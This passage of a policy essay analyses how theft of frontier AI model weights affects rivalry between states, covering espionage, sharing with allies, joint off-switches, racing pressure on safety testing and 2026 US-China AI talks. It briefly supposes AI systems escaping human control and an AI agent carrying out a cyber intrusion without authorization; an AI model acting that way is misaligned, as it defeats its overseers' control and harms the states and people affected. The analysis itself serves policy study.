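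Spying in return also lets the victim learn what the thief is doing, which it needs to know before it can respond sensibly. In the MAIM proposal, espionage is both the first step towards sabotage and a way to avoid unnecessary sabotage. But a target that finds a foreign intruder in its data centre can't easily tell whether the intruder came to watch, copy or destroy.

### Allies and sharing

If B copies A's AI, B may suddenly gain decisive power over C, as the table in the first section shows. A could restore the balance between them by giving C the system too. A and C could also pool their computer chips, work together to find security flaws, and refuse to sell B anything it needs. A victim with many rich allies might therefore lose less from a theft than one with none.

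Each ally that received the weights would be another place to steal them from. If ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40%. The owner could instead keep the weights and let allies use the model over the internet. This would be safer, but the allies would have to trust the owner not to cut them off. Clancy and Naugle expect military, economic and diplomatic pressure to shape access to AI within alliances, and think countries without their own systems will face risks from relying on foreign suppliers.

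The thief can seek allies in the same way. In 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, offered to help developing countries with AI, proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi was not offering stolen technology, and China denies stealing any. But a thief that gave away what it had stolen could make it much harder for other states to organise an alliance against it.

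A leader could also share the technology with its rivals before they stole it, which would give them less reason to steal or attack. Fearon's rising states similarly give away some of their new strength. Selling access might be enough for a rival that wanted economic growth, but not for one that feared domination, because the leader could end the service in a crisis. That rival would lose its fear only if it had the model's weights and enough chips to run them, and the leader could never take the weights back.

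Sharing also makes it easier for terrorists to get the technology. The American and Chinese governments both see this danger, at least by the American account. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let states share the power to stop an AI project without sharing the AI itself. A rival that could shut down the leader's system would have less need to copy it. But no state would want to depend on a system that the other side could shut down during a war, so joint off-switches might work for research projects but not for anything the armed forces used.

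### Does theft make war less likely?

The possibility of theft could calm a rivalry. In the earlier model of preventive war, a state might wait instead of attacking if it thought it could steal the technology. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage in AI short-lived. If leaders on both sides believed this, they would have less reason to race and less to fear from coming second.

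Others expect theft to make the race more dangerous because it leaves the leader less time for safety work. Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead and plans to spend six months testing its next system, but a theft cuts the lead to two months. The developer can then either shorten the tests by at least four months or let the thief overtake it. The thief is under the same pressure and knows less about the system.

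Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Compton's colleagues could also calculate that the real risk was below his limit, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

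Whether a theft calms anyone also depends on who knows about it. A secret theft reassures only the thief, though the victim may keep testing carefully because it still believes it is ahead. A theft that the victim discovers may still reassure the thief, but it alarms the victim and gives it a reason to hurry or retaliate.

The first Soviet atomic bomb had both effects. The two superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but the American monopoly gave way to a race for the hydrogen bomb. That race was dangerous mainly because of what governments might do with the weapons. In a race for superintelligence, rushing could also be fatal if it let a system escape control. Theft therefore looks more likely to reduce danger when AI progress is slow and owners can control their systems. It looks much worse near an intelligence explosion, when a few months of testing might matter more than the balance of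 power.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September they met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House, which prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry gave a similar account, saying the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

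Before a third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because a weapon that needs a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

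None of these announced commitments deals with the theft of AI. The incident channel could still help after a suspected theft if one government could quickly tell the other that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion without authorization. But that government would have to know about the incident first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for telling the other side. A government that had ordered the intrusion could also use the channel to claim falsely that an agent had acted without authorization.

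Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the new American rule on remote access to chips was due to take effect on the day he met Xi. The two are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
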